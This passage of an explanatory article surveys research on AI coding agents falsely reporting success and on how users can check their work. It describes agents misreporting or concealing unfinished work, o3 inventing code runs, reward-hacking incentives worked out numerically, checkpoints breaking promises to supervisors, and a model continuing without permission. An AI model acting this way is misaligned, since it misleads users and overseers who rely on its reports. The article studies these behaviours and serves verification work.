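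The agents that handled everyday apps did worse. The two designs that sometimes admitted failure still reported success in 75.8% of the failures with a recorded verdict. The share was 94.5% for Spotify tasks, which mostly involve looking things up, and 65.2% for Amazon tasks, which require placing an order or making a payment. The Amazon share is presumably lower because failing to place an order is easier to notice.

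### Shaped tasks and model judges

These rates do not estimate how often agents mislead people in everyday work. OverclaimBench uses large, scattered sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims. Real projects are often large and scattered too, but a request for a small bug fix differs from the tasks in these tests. The real sessions that Yang and colleagues and Transluce examined are a better guide to everyday rates.

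The study also used only five tasks, so its 1,140 runs provide much less evidence about other tasks than about these five. The researchers developed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which could have made the results unfairly bad for Anthropic's models, although Opus 5 still had the lowest misleading share. A model might also behave differently if it recognises a test. The researchers kept the prompts neutral to make this less likely but couldn't rule it out.

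Another possible weakness is that a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether each report admitted the gap. Advani's results give good reason to worry about such judges. He had five models read transcripts to tell false successes from real ones, and measured how often each model rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50%. The best score was 64%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message deleted. With that message included, Sonnet scored 58%. The judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence of success. A simple program that counted words and phrases scored about 83%.

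The judge in OverclaimBench had a much easier job because it received a list of the files the agent had and hadn't touched, and only had to compare the wording of the report with that list. When the researchers had it judge each incomplete review eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases, and the overall misleading rate changed by less than one percentage point. A judge can be consistently wrong, but the quoted reports make this unlikely to explain most of the result. The researchers suspect that training rewards the appearance of finished work, but they didn't test this.

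### Reports about software the agent built

Reviewing code is also different from building a feature. It is much easier to show that an agent never opened a file than to show that a refund function follows every rule it should. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) offers some evidence about building. In its benchmark, a coding agent has to create, extend or improve another agent, such as one that translates scientific papers. The coding agent can test its work on a few sample cases, and the researchers then run the finished product on held-out ones. The five models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two versions of DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, all running in Codex.

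Wang and colleagues checked 61 final reports on creating or improving an agent against the records of the work. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports of completed work and none of the 21 reports of partial or failed work.

In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both sample cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. In another, Qwen3.6 said that a web research tool was complete and validated and that every citation led to a source. One round earlier, it had received feedback that both sample cases scored 5 out of 100 and that the judge had found no matching citations.

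If the nine contradictions had fallen at random among the 61 reports, the chance of none landing among the 21 admissions would be less than 2%. Still, with only 21 admissions, the true rate of contradictions among such reports could be as high as about 13%. The result is also partly due to how the reports were categorized, because a report that admits failure contains fewer claims of success to contradict. Even so, it suggests that a user with limited time should check the confident reports first.

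Nine is a conservative count because Wang and colleagues counted a report as contradicted only if it conflicted with what the coding agent had done or seen. Failing the held-out cases wasn't enough. Most of the products worked badly. Those built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the held-out cases, and the 11 that had scored at least 90 on the sample cases averaged 9.9. In one run, Qwen3.6 built a database tool that recognised requests by phrases from the two samples. The tool scored 96 on the samples and failed all six held-out cases, but a report that it handled both samples well would not have counted as contradicted.

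The finished products also reported false results, as the page counter on Leth's website did. In 13 of 33 runs in which the coding agent delivered new features for an existing agent, the resulting software misreported its own results in at least one held-out case. One product reported that it had applied a set of changes to the user's files exactly once, but it had applied none, and an expected file was still missing. Under the instructions for that task, falsely claiming an outcome would score worse than reporting it as unmet.

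## Why training can produce claims of success

Controlled tests measure how often models falsely claim success but reveal much less about why. Much of the discussion of causes began with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. That month Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, based on a version with no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway. When a user asked for a large prime number, the model gave a number and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the user pointed out that it wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error. In another conversation, the model claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

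In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety document published with the new model, that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had finished tasks when it hadn't. OpenAI suggested that a model could learn this behaviour from deceptive text in pretraining, or by tricking a fallible grader in reinforcement learning. A grader is whatever scores the model's attempts during training, such as a test program, another model or a person. OpenAI didn't establish which source was responsible in o3's case.

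### When a false claim pays

A constructed calculation shows how a fallible grader could teach a model to make false claims. Suppose the model has failed at a task and can either claim success or admit the failure. The grader detects a false "done" with probability *d* and gives it a score of 0. If the grader believes the claim, it gives a score of 1, the same as for real success. An honest admission scores *h*. On average, a false claim therefore scores

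(1 − *d*) × 1 + *d* × 0 = 1 − *d*

and claiming success pays more than admitting failure whenever 1 − *d* > *h*.

| False claims the grader catches (*d*) | Score for an admission (*h*) | Average score for a false claim (1 − *d*) | What pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.3 | Claiming success |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.1 | Admitting failure |
| 90% | 0 | 0.1 | Claiming success |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.5 | Admitting failure |

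The grader in the first row catches most false claims, but training with it still encourages them. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the model doesn't have to work this out. If an admission scores nothing, as in the third row, false claims score higher on average unless the grader catches every one.

Developers could also deduct points when the grader catches a false claim of success. Suppose admitting failure scores 0 and an uncaught false claim scores 1. If the grader catches half of the false claims, a deduction of 1 point makes a false claim score the same on average as admitting failure. If it catches only a tenth, the deduction has to be 9 points.

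Raising *h* is another option, but it can teach the model to give up. Suppose a serious attempt lowers the score by 0.05, perhaps through a penalty for long sessions, and succeeds with probability *p*. If the model admits any failure, an attempt scores *p* + (1 − *p*)*h* − 0.05 on average, while giving up immediately scores *h*. The attempt scores higher only if *p*(1 − *h*) > 0.05, which requires a chance of success above about 6% when *h* is 0.2 and above 25% when *h* is 0.8.

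This reasoning applies only if the grader reads the report or judges the work by appearances. In the software engineering part of the Qwen team's training, the closing message didn't affect the reward, so a failed attempt scored the same whether the model admitted the failure or falsely claimed success.

### Training on impossible tasks

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks required network access or hardware that the agent didn't have, and others were far too large. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the model's tools or removed something essential from the request, such as the image that a question was about.

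Impossible tasks avoid much of the difficulty in the calculation because the developer knows that any claim of full success is false, so *d* can be close to 1. Admissions of failure can also score highly without rewarding the model for giving up on a feasible task, although the model still has to learn to tell impossible tasks from feasible ones.

OpenAI then compared how often o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive responses, meaning ones that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions:

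| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing tasks with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

GPT-5 did better than o3 on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle in the coding test. But all three tests closely resemble the new training tasks, and GPT-5 differed from o3 in ways other than this training. On AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, the share correctly declined rose only from 44% with o3 to 53% with GPT-5.

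GPT-5 also did somewhat better than o3 in ordinary use. OpenAI used a monitor to check the models' reasoning in a representative set of conversations, and it flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a labelled set of conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct. The proportion is probably lower in real traffic, because false alarms make up a larger share of flags when deception is rare. This affects the absolute rates more than the comparison between the models.

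OpenAI was still running the same tests in March 2026, on GPT-5.4. But the improvement didn't carry over to every kind of task. GPT-5 agents almost always reported success in the Odoo experiment, and GPT-5.6 Sol concealed most of the gaps in its file reviews in OverclaimBench. This is likely because a disabled tool gives the model a more obvious cue than a broken company policy or an unopened file.

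OpenAI has also tried separating honesty from the rest of the score. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a good answer combines qualities such as correctness, completeness, style and honesty. A single score can therefore reward a polished answer that conceals a shortcut. In the method introduced in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model writes a second message listing any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. The grader scores this confession only for honesty, so confessing doesn't lower the score for the original answer. OpenAI described the work as an early proof of concept.

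### Competing explanations

Graders that reward apparent success are not the only possible cause. The main candidates make different predictions:

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Graders reward apparent success | False claims are more common on work that is hard to check, and may change with the model's beliefs about the grader. |
| Doing the work and reporting it always went together in training | False claims appear even after training with a perfect grader, mostly on tasks unlike the training tasks. |
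| Human raters prefer confident answers | Training on ratings makes wrong answers more convincing, especially if the raters are rushed. |
| The model predicts how such reports usually read | Models make false claims even with little or no reinforcement learning. |
| The model misreads or forgets tool output | Reports err in both directions, and errors increase when evidence is missing or far back in a long session. |

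Several of these causes could operate at once, and some of the evidence fits more than one.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes AI models that appear to succeed at tasks they haven't finished. Greenblatt had used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 heavily, often on large or hard-to-check tasks. Opus 4.5 regularly left parts of such tasks undone, usually the difficult ones, and then claimed to have finished. Its reports contained long lists of accomplishments, sometimes with check marks. Opus 4.6 was better but still had the problem.

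Greenblatt suspects that reinforcement learning rewarded models for skipping parts they might visibly get wrong and not mentioning the omission. The observations fit that explanation but don't test it. Opus 4.5 also tended to stop just before it ran out of context, so it may have learned to stop early to avoid being cut off. That would explain why it left work unfinished, but not why it didn't say so.

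There is experimental evidence that a model's beliefs about its grader can affect its honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences.
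2. They gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could complete the task only by using that tool.
3. They measured how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

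The researchers instilled the beliefs through training because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. The two copies of the late checkpoint differed only in the documents they were trained on, so the difference in how often they broke their promise, 87% versus 9%, is causal evidence that beliefs about the parties' preferences affected the checkpoint's behaviour. The checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before this training, so the larger change was in the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty, which mostly kept its promise.

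To check that the grader mattered in particular, Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences about coding style. They made the grader's preferences conflict with those of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and also made those three conflict with each other. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while the preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. This makes it more likely that reinforcement learning caused the tendency, although the trend comes from a single training run.

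Breaking a promise is different from falsely reporting work, but a model can do both at once. In one transcript, the model broke its promise and didn't tell the user. Whether the late checkpoint would falsify regulatory reports also depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The released o3 had further training, so none of these percentages describe the product people used.

A model may also make false claims without any notion of a grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same research, Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that habitually marks difficult tests to be skipped. Greenblatt similarly suspects that most overselling comes from a mix of habits that scored well in training. Changing such a model's beliefs about the grader might have little effect on its reports.

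An agent could learn the wrong behavior even if its grader made no mistakes. Højmark and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A coding agent might similarly learn to aim for a closing message such as "All tests pass". If every rewarded session ended with a true report of success, training would reinforce both the good work and the message, and the agent would get no practice in reporting failure.

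This account could explain why GPT-5 improved after training on impossible tasks, which separated doing the work from claiming to have done it. The improvement also fits the reward account, because OpenAI changed what it rewarded as well. The coin experiment is causal evidence about an agent in a game, but applying the idea to coding agents is still an analogy. This account also doesn't easily explain why the late o3 checkpoint behaved differently depending on what it believed about the grader.

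The best evidence on human raters comes from Wen and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with a standard method based on human preferences, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made answers more convincing but no more correct. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems.

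Wen and colleagues compared the same models before and after training, so their results are also causal evidence. The models are old, and the study covered answers and programs rather than agents' reports of their actions. But a rater who sees only the final message of a coding session has less information than the study's judges, who could at least read the program.

A model could learn to claim success without any reward, by predicting how reports usually read. Programmers mostly publish changes once the code works, so a model presumably learns from many commit messages and pull requests that describe successful fixes. After a series of edits, the most likely next text is then a cheerful summary. The AppWorld agents that wrote "success" every time ran on models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, which predate most reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Their reports are consistent with prediction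 alone, but these models were also trained on human preferences, so raters may also have influenced them.

Misread or forgotten evidence explains some cases. The agent that filtered a code checker's output had removed the line that would have contradicted its report. Transluce suggested a related cause for o3, which loses access to its reasoning from earlier turns because the system discards it. When a user asks how it got an answer, the model may no longer have that information, and it can either say so or make up a plausible explanation.

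Forgetting doesn't explain the pattern as a whole very well. An assistant that had lost track of a long job should sometimes report finished work as missing. Users have less reason to complain about that kind of mistake, so it may be undercounted, but overstated success dominates most of the records. When Greenblatt asked Opus whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied at once that it hadn't, which suggests that the information was still available.

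There is strong evidence that training has some influence on false claims of success, but nobody seems to have run the most direct test. Researchers could train two copies of a coding agent on the same tasks, one with a grader that checks the closing message against the transcript and the other with a grader that doesn't. If the first copy made far fewer false claims on new tasks, the lack of checking would have to be part of the reason the second copy made more.

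### Whether "lying" is the right word

Lying usually means saying something one believes to be false, and Anthropic's alignment researchers use this definition in their work on lie detection. Under this definition, a model that reports "All clean" because it misread the output is wrong but not lying.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) makes the same distinction between accuracy and honesty. It establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to contradict that belief. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models readily lied under pressure. The models tested are now old, but the result is a reason not to expect false reports to disappear just because models know more.

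It is harder to establish what a model believes in a coding session. Opus quickly admitted the gap when Greenblatt asked, which suggests that it could have written an accurate report. This doesn't prove that it had the gap in mind when it claimed to be finished, because the question may have led it to recheck the transcript. A model might also take the question as a hint that something is missing and agree. One way to test this is to ask the same question after sessions in which the agent did finish. If it still said the work was incomplete, its admissions would be weak evidence of what it believed.

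The model's written reasoning is sometimes much clearer evidence. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the late checkpoint planned to make its promise and then break it, and wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." Forkast reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries left out actions that its reasoning described as cheating. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI has disclosed a case involving instructions to conceal mistakes in task summaries.

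Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complied when its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever runs the service, told it to assert claims it knew to be false. That is lying by the usual definition, but coding agents mostly make false reports without being told to.

These cases show that models can knowingly mislead people, though researchers picked some of the cases because they were striking. Greenblatt considers the behaviour a serious problem but had not seen an Anthropic model lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. Greenblatt attributes most of the behaviour to something more like motivated reasoning.

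"Lying" therefore seems right for the broken promise but too strong for most false success claims. The distinction matters more to developers than to users, who have to check the work either way. An agent that misreads its tools' output may need clearer output, while one that recognises a failure and conceals it needs different training.

### What developers measured in 2026

AI developers now test their own models for false reports of success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes that Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. The companies use different tests, so their figures can't show whose models report more honestly.

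One of Anthropic's tests has models summarise a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarised the system card for Claude Fable 5, the rates of dishonest summaries were:

| Model | Dishonest summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |

Such a large drop suggests that developers can greatly reduce at least some false reports. But Fable 5 misled the user in about three quarters of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The two results are compatible, because a model could learn to report the failures it notices without learning to check its work for gaps.

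Greenblatt offers other reasons why a system card can make a model look better than users find it. Anthropic had described Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as well aligned, but Greenblatt found that they often oversold their work. Part of the difference probably came from Greenblatt's unusually hard tasks. Anthropic may also have improved its models on the things it measured, and it has a commercial interest in good results. Greenblatt still gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks that were just as hard for the newer models.

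In September 2026, OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes continued without permission and failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persist on difficult tasks and keeping it from taking unauthorised action. Simply training an agent not to give up could therefore create other problems.

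OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. The system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes both models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says they did this in two tests, where the obstacle might be a missing file, for example. In simulated workplace tasks, they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra.

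GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If it reports more carefully in tests than in ordinary work, the system card could understate the problem. Højmark and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about this. The system card could also overstate the problem if the model treats an artificial obstacle as part of a game.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced how often it failed to mention obstacles. Instructions can't restore evidence that a model has lost, so in many of the earlier omissions the model must have had enough information to report the obstacle.

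## Checking a claim of success

Better training and clearer instructions can make false reports rarer, but an agent can only report the problems it notices, so users still need a way to check its work. The most direct way is an acceptance test, which someone defines before the work starts and which passes only if the code meets the requirement.

### One test for each clause

The default sorting code in the repair-shop example breaks all three clauses of the shop's rule, but it can still pass a small test. Suppose a developer picks two of the six jobs at random, sorts them with that code and checks the order by hand. The code puts 11 of the 15 possible pairs in the wrong order. The four pairs it sorts correctly are J-4 with J-7, and J-3 with each of the three open jobs. The test would therefore pass about 27% of the time.

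The odds get worse as the code gets better:

| Clause the code gets wrong | Pairs in the wrong order | Chance that a random pair misses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 8 | 7 in 15 |
| Due date | 2 | 13 in 15 |
| Job number | 1 | 14 in 15 |
| All three | 11 | 4 in 15 |

If the agent gets only the job numbers wrong, the mistake shows up only in the pair J-9 and J-10. Even checking eight different random pairs would find it just over half the time.

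Writing the tests from the rule removes the need for luck. Each statement in the rule gets a test that fails if the code ignores it. The clause about due dates makes two statements, so it gets two tests:

| Statement in the rule | Jobs, in the order the test supplies them | Correct order | Order from the default code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, then Open, then Parked | J-3, J-9, J-7 | J-7, J-9, J-3 | J-9, J-3, J-7 (fails) |
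| Jobs with no due date come first | J-9, J-12 | J-12, J-9 | J-9, J-12 (fails) |
| Earlier due dates come before later ones | J-5, J-7 | J-7, J-5 | J-7, J-5 (passes) |
| Lower job numbers come first | J-10, J-9 | J-9, J-10 | J-10, J-9 (fails) |

The third test adds J-5, a new urgent job due on 9 May, because code that ignores which date is earlier could still sort all six original jobs correctly. J-4 has both an earlier date and a lower number than J-7, so sorting those two by number happens to give the right order. A developer who tested only with the shop's current list would miss the bug.

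The order of the jobs in a test's input also matters. Python's sort keeps tied items in their input order, so code that ignored job numbers would pass the last test if J-9 came first.

The expected results have to come from the rule and not from the code. Here are two tests of the same pair:

```python
def test_from_the_rule():
    assert sort_ids("J-10", "J-9") == ["J-9", "J-10"]

def test_from_the_code():   # copies what the code does now
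    assert sort_ids("J-10", "J-9") == ["J-10", "J-9"]
```

The default code fails the first test and passes the second. If someone later corrected the code, the second test would fail, and an agent might put the mistake back to make the test pass.

### Tests written by agents

Agents seem to carry mistakes over from code to tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write Python programs for benchmark tasks. The researchers kept programs that gave wrong answers and measured how often the models' own tests exposed the fault. Tests written before the code caught 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after it. Both figures are low partly because the researchers selected faults that were hard to detect.

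Describing the intended behaviour doesn't fully solve this if the model can still see the faulty code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that the code had to come out of the prompt entirely. A team could ask for the tests in a separate session that has the rule but not the code.

Giving the test writer the rules makes a large difference. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), Claude models wrote small functions from short tickets, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for them. In one condition, Sonnet received a list of rules and wrote one test for each. In the other, it received only the ticket and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases, and it wrote the same number of tests. Sonnet then repaired any code that failed a test, whichever model had written it, and Haeri and Ghelichi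 scored the final code on held-out tests.

With the list of rules, the final code was correct 38 percentage points more often, whether Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 wrote it. Tests based on the rules never rejected correct code, while tests based on the ticket rejected it 33% of the time. Without a rule to check against, Sonnet sometimes made up a requirement and failed the code for not meeting it.

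Some of this is unsurprising, because the tickets deliberately left out requirements that were on the list. But tickets usually leave out project-specific requirements anyway. Having the rules mattered much more than how they were formatted. In one comparison, Sonnet caught all 30 bugs when it had the rules as a list, 27 when it had them as a plain paragraph, and 2 when it planned its tests without them. Writing one test per clause therefore mostly helps to avoid leaving out a requirement.

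A model that has the rule can still write poor tests. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that generated tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the model had both a description of the correct behaviour and inputs that triggered the fault. The study kept only the hardest faults, which probably explains much of the difference from Haeri and Ghelichi's result. It still suggests that a person should check the expected answers in any important test.

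Many of the tests that agents add to real projects check very little. A test normally needs an assertion, a line that makes it fail if some condition is false. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) classified the assertions in 86,156 test-file changes from 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. In 80.2% of the changes, the agent added no assertion or only a weak one, such as a check that a result exists.

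That figure probably makes the agents look worse than they were, because the existing files they changed may already have contained good assertions. Among newly created test files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer agents may do better. But the method classifies assertions only by their form. A check that the sorted list contains six jobs would count as strong, even though the default sorting code would pass it.

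Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, asked whether writing tests helps agents fix bugs. They studied six models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 created test files in 83.6% of the tasks and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 created them in only 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Chen and colleagues then told two models to write new test files and two others not to:

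| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Kimi used about half as many input tokens when it wrote no tests. But each model attempted each task only once per condition, so a real loss of several percentage points for Kimi or DeepSeek is still possible. The agents could also run the project's existing tests.

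The contents of the test files may explain why they made so little difference. All five models that regularly wrote tests used more print statements than assertions. Opus averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions on the tasks it solved. Printing a value is a sensible way to explore unfamiliar code, but a print statement doesn't fail when the value is wrong. An agent that reports testing its work may only have printed some values that looked right.

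### Asking a model to review the code

Asking an agent to review its own code takes less effort than writing tests, but the result depends heavily on what it is asked. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* describes March 2026 trials on ten faults that appear only under heavy use. Its author, who posts as KatanaLarp, had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 write code and then review it in the same session.

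In one scenario, the models wrote a scheduler for jobs such as sending a daily email. If a company runs two copies of the program, both send the email and customers get it twice. When asked an open question about whether they had any concerns, four of the models never mentioned this, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time. When asked what happens if two copies run at once, all five explained the fault every time. Overall, the open question exposed 13% of the faults that depended on how the software was deployed, and the pointed questions exposed 100%.

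The models also vouched for incorrect code. In another scenario, the review praised the code for handling one row at a time, when it actually loaded an entire database table into memory before writing anything to a file. A large enough table would crash the server.

A pointed question reveals much of the answer, so the 100% is less impressive than it sounds. The post also doesn't give a figure for how often such questions lead a model to report faults in correct code. KatanaLarp points out that a developer who knows what to ask would probably have caught the fault anyway. If somebody at the repair shop asked the agent where jobs with no due date go, it would presumably give the accurate answer, "at the end", but only a person who knows the shop's rule would recognise that as a mistake.

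Checking work in a new session seems to help. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that models reviewed work better in a new session than in the one that had produced it. A second review in the original session showed no clear benefit over the first. The new-session and original-session reviews also differed in language, which may have affected the comparison.

Even separate review agents miss many bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), review agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They rarely ran the code. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request description both described the code as correct. A pull request description is much like a work report, so a false report can mislead the reviewer as well as the user. It may be better to withhold the report until the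 reviewer has examined the code.

### Checks built from instruction files

A team can also turn the rules in its instruction file into automatic checks. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that uses language models to do this in three steps:

1. It splits the file into separate instructions and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only.
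2. It generates a small program to check each rule. Some of these programs inspect commands, some search the code for forbidden patterns, and some examine how the parts of the project depend on one another.
3. It runs the checks while the agent works. For example, the instruction file for Microsoft's VS Code editor forbids the command `npm run compile`. If an agent tries to use it, ContextCov blocks the command and shows the agent the rule.

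If a rule requires judgment, a language model assesses the code instead and can only issue a warning.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks in 12 projects, with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent had the instruction file in every condition:

| Extra feedback | Fixes with no detected violation | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Review by Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.3% | 52.3% |
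| ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The middle column favours ContextCov because it counts violations using ContextCov's own checks. The agent had seen the results of those checks and had up to five rounds to satisfy them, much like an agent working with visible tests. When Opus judged the finished work instead, it approved 50.3% of the fixes it had helped to correct and only about 30% of the others. Each method therefore scored best when judged by its own standard. The last column is more independent, and it at least shows that enforcing the rules didn't stop the agent from fixing bugs.

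ContextCov also raises false alarms. Human reviewers examined 384 of the violations it reported in the projects' existing code and judged 82.8% to be real. Some of the mistakes come from a deliberate trade-off. Given the instruction "Use pnpm", a tool for installing code packages, ContextCov blocks three rival tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant the rule for only one folder. The 82.8% figure does not measure how many real violations the checks missed.

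Checks like these suit rules about commands, style and structure. A rule that refunds above $500 need a manager's approval is about what the finished program does, so an ordinary acceptance test suits it better. Sharma also acknowledges that no system can reliably enforce an instruction that is missing or too vague.

### Comparing the report with the transcript

Tests and reviews examine the code, but a user may also want to check the report itself. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this. It runs on GPT-6 Astra, picks out the checkable claims in a work report and compares each one with the transcript up to that point. Its instructions draw on the kinds of false claims the researchers had found in real sessions.

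They compared it with GPT-6 Astra given only a plain request to find any unfaithful claims. Human annotators had already labelled 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Accurate claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

Yang and colleagues summarise the results with a measure called macro-F1. For FaithDetector, the calculation goes like this:

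1. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really were false or unsupported: 421 / (421 + 42) = 90.9%.
2. Recall is the share of false or unsupported claims that the tool flagged: 421 / 484 = 87.0%.
3. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 88.9%. It is low if either part is low, so a tool can't get a good score by flagging everything.
4. The same calculation for the accurate claims gives 97.2%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 93.06%.

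The plain request had an F1 score of 67.9% on false claims and 92.9% on accurate ones. The average of the two, the macro-F1, was 80.42%. It gives both groups equal weight, although accurate claims were almost four times as common. FaithDetector's error rates are more useful to a user. It missed about one false claim in eight, and about one in 11 of its alarms was mistaken.

In one report, the agent described a list as having "infinite scroll", but the user had to press a "Load more" button to see more items. FaithDetector caught this and the plain request didn't. In one of its false alarms, FaithDetector flagged a report that `npm install` had created package-lock.json. The file hadn't existed before, the command had succeeded, and it normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged the report because the agent never checked that the file was there, and a stricter annotator might have done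 the same.

The annotators and the tool could also miss some of the same problems, since the same researchers were responsible for both. Comparing a report with the transcript can't expose incorrect code if the report describes that code accurately, as with the repair-shop report that the jobs were sorted by status, due date and job number.

Users can make some of these comparisons themselves. Yang and colleagues suggest asking whether the evidence comes from the version the claim is about. In one of their cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for the previous version, as the new one hadn't started yet. They also suggest that reports should name the version, the test conditions and anything still unchecked, which would make such a mistake easier to see.

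### Permission to change nothing

All of these checks come after the agent has claimed success. Another approach is to let the agent finish without claiming a fix. In spring 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich gave agents 235 reports of bugs that the projects had already fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, though agents could still add tests or documentation. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 24% of the tasks. The rate rose to only 30% when the researchers told it to reproduce the bug before fixing it, but it reached 77% when they also told it to stop if the bug was gone.

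The full paper, by Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, used 200 tasks and a somewhat different setup. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report and nothing else | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
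| Reproduce the bug, and if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

GPT-5.4 mini started from 60.5% here and 24% in the earlier version, presumably because the tasks and prompts differed. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

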